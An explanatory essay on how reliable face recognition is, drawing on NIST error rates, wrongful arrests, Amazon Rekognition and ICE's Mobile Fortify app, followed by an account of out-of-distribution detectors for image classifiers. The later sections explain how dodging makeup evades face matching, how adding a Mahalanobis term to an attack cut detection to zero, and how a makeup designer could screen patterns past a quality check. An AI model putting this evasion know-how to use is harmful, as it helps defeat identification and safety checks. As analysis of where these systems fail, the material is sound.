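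| Search picture | Database | Best algorithm | Neurotechnology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mugshot | 12 million mugshots | 0.12% | 0.65% |
| Mugshot, at least 12 years apart | 3 million mugshots | 0.20% | 2.86% |
| Cheap webcam | 1.6 million mugshots | 0.65% | 1.82% |
| Side view | 1.6 million mugshots | 5.89% | 16.00% |
| Border crossing | 1.6 million visa photos | 0.16% | 0.72% |
| Immigration kiosk | 1.6 million visa photos | 4.77% | 24.12% |

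The kiosk pictures are hard to match because people look down at a touchscreen, sometimes by more than 45 degrees, and the camera may cut off a tall person's face above the eyes. Even the best algorithm missed about 30 times as many people there as at the border crossing. The choice of algorithm also matters more when pictures are bad.

When NIST removed the threshold and checked only whether the right person came first on the list, Neurotechnology's miss rate on kiosk pictures fell from 24.12% to 5.10%. So in almost a fifth of the searches, the right person was at the top of the list but scored below the threshold. The same could happen to someone in dodging makeup. A live camera would raise no alert, but a detective searching a database with the same picture might still see the right name first.

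The programs have improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, and that it made over 40% fewer errors on border pictures than its 2025 entry. Grother searched for himself among 12 million other people, with a 2004 portrait as the stored picture. In the 2026 version of this test, algorithms ranked him first, with a high score, even when the search picture was a 2014 photograph in full profile. He is only one person, but the result fits the general trend.

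Face recognition is still less reliable when years pass between the two pictures, especially for young people. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored picture showed them as young teenagers and the search picture was taken ten years later. Some misses in such tests come from bad test pictures rather than recognition errors. Every algorithm's miss rate fell after NIST (2021) removed unsuitable pictures from its mugshot tests, including tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts.

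The table has no pictures of people wearing makeup meant to defeat the software, so these rates don't predict how a system will handle such faces.

### False matches get noticed and misses don't

A fooling image makes a match score too high, and dodging makeup makes it too low. People eventually discover a false match, because someone who has been wrongly stopped can object and show a passport. The US Federal Trade Commission found that face recognition in the shops of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had generated thousands of false matches, and barred the company from using it for five years. Nobody could compile a list of the shoplifters whom the system failed to recognise, because they walked past unnoticed.

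At the station, more than 99.9% of "no match" results are right, whether or not the listed people wear makeup. When 50 listed people pass with bare faces, the system finds no match for 99,945 passers-by and is wrong about five of them. When the 50 wear makeup, it finds no match for 99,975 and is wrong about 35. A camera that never raised an alert would be right about 99.95% of passers-by.

The operator may notice that alerts have dropped from 55 to 25, but the same drop would occur if about 17 listed people had passed with bare faces instead of 50 with makeup. To tell these two cases apart, the police would need to know who had passed.

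When a search has no score threshold, missing the right person can lead to a false match. Detectives often ask for a fixed number of candidates, say eight, and the program returns eight faces however low their scores are. If the person they want isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, which Grother describes as a false alarm rate of 100% before a human looks at the list. Makeup that pushes the right person off the list also leaves only wrong candidates, so a successful disguise could put a stranger under suspicion.

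### Amazon's 80%

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) spent $12.33 testing Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, on the members of the US Congress. Snow (2018) explains in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the ACLU compared each member's photograph with 25,000 arrest photos, using the default settings. The software matched 28 members with other people who had been arrested.

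The default "confidence threshold" was 80%. An officer could easily take this to mean that at least four out of five matches are right, yet all 28 were wrong. The system compared 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, or about 13.4 million pairs, so the false match rate was low, at roughly one in half a million. But if no member of Congress is among the arrest photos, every match must be wrong, whatever the threshold.

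Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. A spokesperson said 80% was acceptable for pictures of hot dogs and chairs, but the company advised police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon, recommended 99% in a blog post and reported that misidentifications fell to zero when the company reran the test on a larger dataset. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) dates the post to the day after the ACLU published its results.

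Amazon was right that a higher threshold removes false matches, but neither 80% nor 99% is the probability that a match is right. Amazon also changed its own advice from 95% to 99%, so it could hardly expect every police force to know which threshold to use.

Snow also reports that nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. That is about 11 people, compared with the five or six expected from their share of Congress. The numbers are small, but the disparity is in the same direction as in NIST's much larger tests.

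### Searching with someone else's face

Police sometimes run face recognition searches on pictures that aren't photos of the suspect. *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a 2019 report from Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, describes how New York police analysts sometimes used a photo of a celebrity they thought resembled the suspect. Analysts also submitted forensic sketches, but these searches fail in the vast majority of cases.

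In the best-known case, from 2017, a camera filmed a suspected thief, but a search with his picture found nobody. Detectives thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a high-quality photograph of Harrelson. They chose a man from the results who they believed was the suspect. The police eventually arrested him for petty theft, according to Georgetown Law's *Clare Garvie (L’15) of the Center on Privacy & Technology*.

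The scores in that search measured how much each candidate resembled Harrelson. If the suspect and a candidate each have a match score of 0.5 with the actor, both their embeddings lie 60 degrees from his, and the angle between them could be anything from 0 to 120 degrees. If the two faces have nothing else in common, that angle is likely to be about 76 degrees, which gives a match score of 0.25. At a threshold of 0.35, both men match Harrelson but not each other.

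The police may still have arrested the right man, but the detectives, not the software, linked him to the thief. They did so by eye, after the software had given them a list of men who look like Woody Harrelson.

### From a 93% score to an arrest

In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gives the account from the lawsuit he filed in June 2026. A sheriff's office employee ran grainy surveillance pictures through a face recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked his photograph out of a line-up, and the police obtained a warrant.

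The program had reported a similarity of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. That doesn't mean that only 7% of matches with that score are wrong. The program used algorithms from Idemia, the company that leads NIST's mugshot tests, but a low error rate on mugshots is weak evidence of accuracy on a grainy picture.

The line-up was not independent evidence, although it seemed to confirm the match. The program selects candidates who look like the suspect, so a false match tends to be a lookalike. If the police put this lookalike among randomly chosen faces, a witness who honestly picks the face most like the suspect's will pick him. Human review has a similar weakness. Grother notes that algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, although people may be better at ruling someone out, for example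 by spotting a small feature that appears in only one picture.

Evidence that didn't depend on resemblance suggested that Dillon was not the suspect. According to the ACLU, a restaurant employee had called the suspect a "regular", and a search of number plate cameras had not found Dillon's car near the restaurant. The police left this evidence out of their warrant application. The prosecutor later dropped the charges. The ACLU knows of 15 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false match.

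Right on Crime's *When Technology Gets It Wrong* quotes the Orlando police policy that a search result is only a lead and doesn't justify an arrest. The rule is sound, but an officer can satisfy it with a line-up like Dillon's, without anyone checking where the suspect was.

### Can a phone settle who someone is?

US immigration officers use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to search government databases for the faces they photograph. An ACLU lawyer interviewed in Democracy Now!'s *ICE Agents Film Minnesota Protesters & Immigrants* (2026) said the databases hold more than 200 million images. If the app compared a face with 200 million different people at a false match rate of one in 100 million, two strangers would score above the threshold on average. About 86% of searches for someone who wasn't in the databases would return at least one wrong person. The real rate may be much lower, since the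 operator can set a stricter threshold or search only some of the images, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hasn't published it.

According to media reports, ICE can treat a match from its face recognition app as a definitive determination of someone's immigration status, even against contrary evidence. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, cited these reports when it asked the agency to stop using the app. DHS told Mother Jones (2026) that the app is a lawful tool that supports "accurate identity and immigration-status verification", but declined to answer detailed questions about its use. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the technology magazine WIRED concluded that the app can't verify who people are.

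Two incidents in Minneapolis show the stakes. Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, a US citizen, told Mother Jones that officers scanned his face in January 2026 and the app returned the profile of a man named Ali. The officers scanned him again, couldn't identify him and left. A lawyer for Mubashir Khalif Hussen, also a citizen, said officers refused to look at Hussen's passport card and drove him away to scan his face. They released him after the scan, once he had persuaded them to look at the card.

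Neither account gives an error rate for the app, which DHS has used more than 100,000 times. But in Hussen's case, officers considered the evidence in the wrong order. He had a passport card, so they could have checked his identity by comparing his face with his own passport picture, which is much more reliable than searching through millions of faces.

### What does a high score support?

Under good conditions, a high score is strong evidence that two pictures show the same person. Grother says that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the operator uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, the stored picture isn't too old, and the search picture is unmanipulated and of good enough quality. Ideally, the head is turned or tipped by no more than about 5 degrees. He adds that twins, covered faces, attacks and demographic differences can still cause problems.

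First, a user can't tell from the score whether the person is in the database. In the 2023 mugshot test, the best algorithm found 99.88% of the people who were in the database and returned a false match in 0.3% of searches for people who weren't. At those rates, 99.7% of matches are right if half of all searches are for people in the database, but only 77% are right if one search in a hundred is, even with the same algorithm, threshold and picture quality.

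For one-to-one checks, such as unlocking a phone, this matters much less because most people who attempt them are honest. Apple puts Face ID's false match rate at about one in a million, though it says the rate is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. Such rates describe strangers who aren't trying to pass as anyone else, so they don't apply to impersonators like the makeup artists Drozdowski and colleagues studied.

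## Can a classifier tell that an input is unusual?

A program can use a classifier's logits or features to flag many unusual inputs. The best current detectors reject nearly all pictures that look nothing like the training data, but they accept most photographs of objects that closely resemble one of the classes without belonging to any. They also do much worse when someone who knows how they work tries to fool them. Developers often start with a simpler correction that adjusts the classifier's confidence to match its accuracy. This works well on pictures similar to the training data but may not work on others.

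### Correcting confidence with a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between the logits and lowers the confidence. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose $T$ by running the trained classifier on labelled pictures kept out of the training data and picking the value that gives the lowest average loss, $-\log p_y$.

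If a two-class classifier's logits always differ by 3, its confidence is always about 0.95. If it is right about only 80 of 100 test pictures, the average loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.8, which requires a logit gap of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 3/1.39, or about 2.16, gives that gap and makes the classifier perfectly calibrated on pictures like these.

Suppose someone gives the classifier a picture of static for which the logits differ by 6. Temperature scaling lowers the confidence from 0.998 to 0.94. The developers chose the temperature without using any static, so there was no reason to expect a sensible value here. With only two classes, temperature scaling also can't change which of two pictures gets the higher confidence.

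The method works well on familiar pictures. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. An alternative with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the error to 25.5% because it fitted the quirks of a small set of pictures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls the method the simplest and most effective correction of its kind. But the method can make calibration worse on unfamiliar pictures, as Hekler and colleagues found with heavily corrupted photographs.

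### Scoring how familiar an input is

A detector scores each input and rejects those that fall below a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures pass, then report how many foreign pictures also pass. Another common measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a random familiar picture scores higher than a random foreign one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

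The simplest score is the confidence itself, $\max_k p_k$, also called the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested it on a digit classifier that gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because the digits usually received even higher confidence. Confidence can therefore help detect unusual inputs even when it is badly misleading as a probability.

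The same score can also help with a different task, finding wrong answers about familiar pictures. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that plain confidence often did better at this than newer scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. A user who wants to catch both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs may need two scores.

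Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards:

$$S(x) = \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The quantity $-S(x)$ is called the energy, so familiar pictures should have low energy. The logarithm of the confidence equals the largest logit minus $S(x)$, and this subtraction removes the overall level of the logits. In the earlier example, two pictures had the same confidence, but one had logits of 12, 10, 10 and 10 and the other −8, −10, −10 and −10. $S(x)$ is 12.3 for the first picture and −7.7 for the second.

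In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier of small photographs gave a confidence of 1.0 to one of its own test pictures and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. Their energy scores, 11.19 and 7.11, were much easier to tell apart. Across six collections of outside pictures, the average share that passed as familiar fell from 51.0% with confidence to 33.0% with energy. On pictures of textures, however, the AUROC fell from 88.5% with confidence to 85.2% with energy.

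Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar pictures, but Marín's argument about the level of the logits implies that the training loss alone doesn't guarantee this. When Liu and colleagues also trained the network to give foreign pictures high energy, the average share of these that passed fell to 3.3%. This extra training requires a collection of foreign pictures.

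### Distance between features

The Mahalanobis detector uses the features that the network computes before its last layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, find the average features $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data. They also compute a table of numbers $\Sigma$, the covariance, which describes how much the features usually vary within a class and which of them vary together. The score of a picture with features $f(x)$ is

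$$M(x) = \max_c \, -\big(f(x) - \mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x) - \mu_c\big)$$

The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance from the input's features to the nearest class average, measured relative to the usual variation within a class. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 within a class and another by 10, independently of each other. If a picture differs from the class average by 5 in both, the first feature adds 25 to the squared distance and the second adds only 0.25, because a difference of 5 is ordinary for the second feature.

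With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar photographs passed, the basic version rejected 54.5% of pictures of house numbers, while using confidence rejected 32.5%. Changing each picture slightly to increase its score and combining the distances from several layers raised the basic version's rate to 96.4%.

Lee and colleagues chose the weight of each layer by fitting a second model to validation examples. If those examples include pictures from the same foreign collection as the test, the result may not carry over to other collections. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compared a series of ways to combine such measurements, and the reported results improved along the series. The improvement disappeared when the researchers left a whole foreign collection out of the fitting and tested on it.

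Distances between features also can't reveal a difference that the network never learned to represent. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7% on dogs, barely better than guessing. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved the detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the foreign pictures to find those combinations, and the best combinations for one collection could make detection worse on another.

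### Modelling the pictures directly

Generative models can give a higher likelihood to pictures unlike their training data than to pictures that resemble it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model on CIFAR-10 and calculated how many bits per pixel value it would need to encode new pictures, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The model needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for pictures of house numbers.

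Each picture has 3,072 values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. Comparing geometric means, the model gave house numbers a density about $2^{3300}$ times as high as the kind of picture it was trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in three different types of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the CIFAR-10 photographs higher likelihoods than house numbers. This fits the explanation that unfamiliar pictures get high likelihoods when they are simpler than the training pictures.

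### An extra class for everything else

Another approach adds a class for foreign inputs and makes its logit grow faster than the others. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, used it to prevent the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues had proved for ReLU networks. Their extra logit uses the squares of the features $G(x)$:

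$$z_{K+1} = w \cdot G(x)^2 + b, \qquad \text{with every number in } w \text{ above zero}$$

The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the features, while the extra logit uses the features' squares. If the features grow without limit, the extra logit must eventually overtake all the others. For example, suppose a network has a single feature $\alpha$, two ordinary classes with logits $0.7\alpha$ and $0.2\alpha$, and an extra class with logit $0.05\alpha^2 - 3$.

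| $\alpha$ | Largest ordinary logit | Extra logit | Softmax value, leading ordinary class | Softmax value, extra class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.4 | −2.8 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 14 | 17 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Rashid and colleagues proved that with this construction, no ordinary class's softmax value can approach 1 as an input grows. For ReLU networks, they proved the stronger result that the extra class eventually gets the highest softmax value as almost any input grows. The fooling class that Nguyen and colleagues added in 2014 had no such guarantee because its logit was an ordinary weighted sum.

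The middle row of the table shows the limit of the theorem. The classifier chooses the extra class only when the features are large enough, and until then the confidence can still rise to 0.99. Photographs have a maximum brightness, so their features may never get that large. To detect more realistic foreign pictures, Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on an auxiliary collection of them. How well this works depends on whether the collection resembles the inputs the classifier later receives.

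### How well do detectors work now?

How well a detector recognizes unusual images depends mainly on how closely they resemble the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a CLIP-based detector tested with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. It accepts no handwritten digits as familiar, but it accepts 37.3% of photographs from CIFAR-100, which are similar in style but show other objects.

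In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators compared these with similar classes, searched for copies online and consulted a language model's descriptions. They identified 655 photographs that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

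The table shows how many foreign pictures a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The classifier is EVA02-L, a large recent vision transformer. The researchers picked the best of 21 detectors for each collection.

| Foreign pictures | Share accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Plants | 1.2% |
| Varied web photographs (OpenImage-O) | 5.8% |
| Photographs checked by hand (NINCO) | 16.9% |
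| Textures | 21.2% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet photographs | 65.0% |

The best of eight classifiers accepted 64.4% of the mislabelled photographs, and the older ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. The photographs were hard cases by design, since each had already misled the people who built ImageNet. Users are also least likely to notice this kind of mistake.

Models that compare pictures with captions did somewhat better when given a longer list of names. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 names closely related to each ImageNet class and added about 19,600 of them as alternatives. A picture that fits the alternatives better than the ImageNet classes gets a low score. With this list, the best model accepted 51.3% of the mislabelled photographs. When they added the correct names instead, it accepted only 6.0%. The model could therefore distinguish these objects from the ImageNet classes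 once it had their names, but a user who knew all the names in advance would have little need for a detector.

No detector works best for every model and every kind of image. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the original training method, then declined slightly as newer methods raised accuracy further. The kind of image can matter even more than the training. In *SABRE* (2026), the confidence-based detectors that led on natural photographs did worse than chance on images of medical tissue, rating familiar tissue as more unusual than real outliers, while the Mahalanobis detector remained effective.

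Even a decent detector raises many false alarms when unusual pictures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are unusual, and the detector flags 35% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 35 unusual pictures and 495 familiar ones, so only about 7% of the pictures it flags are unusual.

### Altered until people can't recognise them

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested detectors on pictures that keep their label while becoming unrecognisable. Borji reversed the usual adversarial example by requiring a large change and an unchanged answer. If $x$ is the original picture, $y$ its label and $x'$ the altered picture, the conditions are

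$$\|x' - x\| \geq \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y$$

The attack is white-box. At each step, it changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss for the original label, which keeps the model confident. If the total change is then smaller than $\epsilon$, the attack moves the picture further from the original. The main experiments used 60 steps and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The largest change had a size of 16, or about 0.29 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. At that size, the objects had turned into coloured noise.

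To estimate how recognisable the pictures still were, Borji gave them to VGG-11, a network of a different design that had no part in the attack. For comparison, he used random noise of the same size. He also ran a pilot with five people, who chose from the ten classes or answered "cannot tell".

| Size of change | Attacked network | Independent network | Independent network, random noise | People |
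| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 54% | 88% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 15% | 37% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% |

The attacked network's confidence stayed at about 1.0 throughout. Its accuracy was 100% because Borji kept only pictures that the network classified correctly before and after the attack, though the attack nearly always succeeded. The independent network did much better on the altered pictures than on random noise, so the attack preserved some structure that both networks could use.

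Five people are too few for precise figures. At the largest change they made only 12 judgements, of which one was right (8%). The drop from 88% is still far too large to be chance. It also suggests that the independent network's figure of 48.5% overstates how well people recognise these pictures.

Borji then set three detectors so that each would wrongly flag 5% of ordinary pictures. The confidence and energy detectors flagged none of the altered pictures. The confidence detector was almost bound to miss them, because the attack raises the softmax value of the original label, and a detector that rejects low confidence can't catch a picture with a confidence of 1.0.

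The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of the altered pictures, compared with 70% of real house numbers. It flagged them all even when the change had a size of only 1 and people recognised 88% of the pictures, so it seems to have detected traces of the attack in the features rather than the loss of anything people could recognise. On another kind of network, a small vision transformer, it caught only 43% to 50% of them.

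This success ended when the attacker took the detector into account. Borji added the Mahalanobis distance, with a small weight, to the quantity that the attack minimises:

$$\text{loss for the original label} + \lambda \times \text{Mahalanobis distance}$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, detection fell from 100% to 0%, while the attack still succeeded every time and the change to the input was just as large. A second Mahalanobis detector, which Borji had fitted on separate data, also caught nothing, so an attacker doesn't need to know the detector's exact parameters.

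Training against ordinary adversarial examples didn't help either. A network trained this way resisted 45% of small attacks but none of the large ones. Comparing two networks' answers might catch more, because a second network often didn't give the altered pictures their original label. On larger photographs, it kept that label for about 10% of the moderately altered pictures and none of the most heavily altered ones. But an attacker who expects the comparison can attack both networks at once, as Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search did with three.

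### Why the calibration error stayed near zero

The expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 0.00 on Borji's altered pictures. The original label still counted as the right answer, so accuracy was 100%, and confidence was about 100%.

When a photograph of a dog has been changed into coloured noise, its label in the test data is still "dog". The network is right, and its confidence is justified, if the question is which photograph the picture came from, but "dog" is hardly a right answer to whether the picture shows a dog when people can't find one. If an answer counted as right only when people could recognise the object, accuracy at the largest change would fall to 8% and the calibration error would be about 0.92.

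The calculation is the same in both cases. The only difference is which answers count as right. The person who labels the pictures decides that, because the calibration formula doesn't specify it.

### Checking a painted face

Face recognition systems have two checks that resemble these detectors. One is open-set rejection, which allows for people who aren't in the database by returning no match when nobody's match score exceeds the threshold. The other is an image quality score, which estimates whether a picture is good enough to compare.

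Open-set rejection can stop an impersonator whose made-up face isn't close enough to the target's, but it can't expose someone who wants to avoid recognition, because "no match" is the result she wants. Her low match scores don't distinguish her from passers-by who aren't on the watchlist, because their scores are low too.

A quality score can give the operator more information, because it doesn't depend on who is in the database. Some programs measure separate properties, such as sharpness, lighting, the angle of the head and whether something covers the face. Others use the recognition network itself. They may compute the embedding several times, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and give the picture a low score if the results vary a lot.

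The length of the embedding can also serve as a quality score. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, much as softmax output doesn't change when the same number is added to every logit, so the embeddings (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have the same match score with every other face. Some developers train their networks to produce shorter embeddings for poor pictures, and the length then gives information about picture quality that the match score leaves out.

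Such checks are best at catching pictures that are accidentally bad. They can reject the tiny, blurred faces that, as Grother warned, sometimes produce high match scores between strangers. They can also prompt a traveller at an immigration kiosk to look up before the system takes another picture.

Image quality checks may also catch some painted faces. Heavy paint around the eyes could trigger a check for covered features or make an embedding unstable. But the painted volunteers in Borsukiewicz and colleagues' study sat for sharp, evenly lit portraits, which should pass any check for blur, lighting or pose. The everyday makeup that Guetta and colleagues designed would be even harder to flag without also rejecting many people in ordinary makeup. The same problem affects makeup attack detectors.

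The harm from a false rejection depends on where the camera is. Suppose a quality check flags 2% of ordinary faces and 80% of painted ones. At a border gate with 1,000 honest travellers, 20 have to try again or see an officer, which is a manageable nuisance. At a station, nobody can ask the crowd to pose again. If 100,000 people pass through, 50 of them painted, the check flags 40 painted faces and about 2,000 ordinary ones, so only about one flag in 50 is right.

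The people a quality check rejects aren't a random sample. Someone with a large facial tattoo, a birthmark or a bandage may fail every time. If the check responds to dark pictures, it may reject people with dark skin more often in poor light. An operator who treats a low quality score as a sign of guilt would be punishing people for their appearance or for the lighting. Using a low score to request another picture or a human check is much easier to defend.

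### Accidents and attacks

The benchmark figures come from pictures that are unusual by accident. If a wildlife camera sometimes photographs an unfamiliar animal, the operator can estimate from past pictures how many of these a detector will miss. But an attacker chooses the input to defeat detection, so a detector that misses 5% of accidental cases may miss every deliberate one.

Detectors can fail on adversarial inputs even when the attacker isn't trying to evade them. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested detectors on adversarial examples made only to fool a classifier, and several strong ones did barely better than chance on at least one of four networks. Their own detector combines the energy score with two others. One measures how easily a small change to the features would alter the classifier's answer, and the other measures how much the softmax values change when the picture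 is flipped or cropped. On average it did better than 15 other detectors on all four networks. But the attacks weren't designed to evade it, so the result doesn't show how well it would do against an attacker who knew how it worked.

Face paint gives an attacker less freedom than editing pixels does. Borji's attack could adjust thousands of colour values by tiny amounts, while a brush makes broad marks that have to work in changing light. So a quality check that a digital attack could easily evade might still make effective makeup harder to design.

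The designer can respond by testing patterns in advance and discarding those that fail the check. Suppose a quality check flags 80% of the patterns that lower the match score enough to prevent a match. If she tries 20 of them, and the results are independent, she has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that passes. If her copy of the check behaves like the operator's, the pattern she then wears should pass the operator's check too, despite the 80% detection rate.
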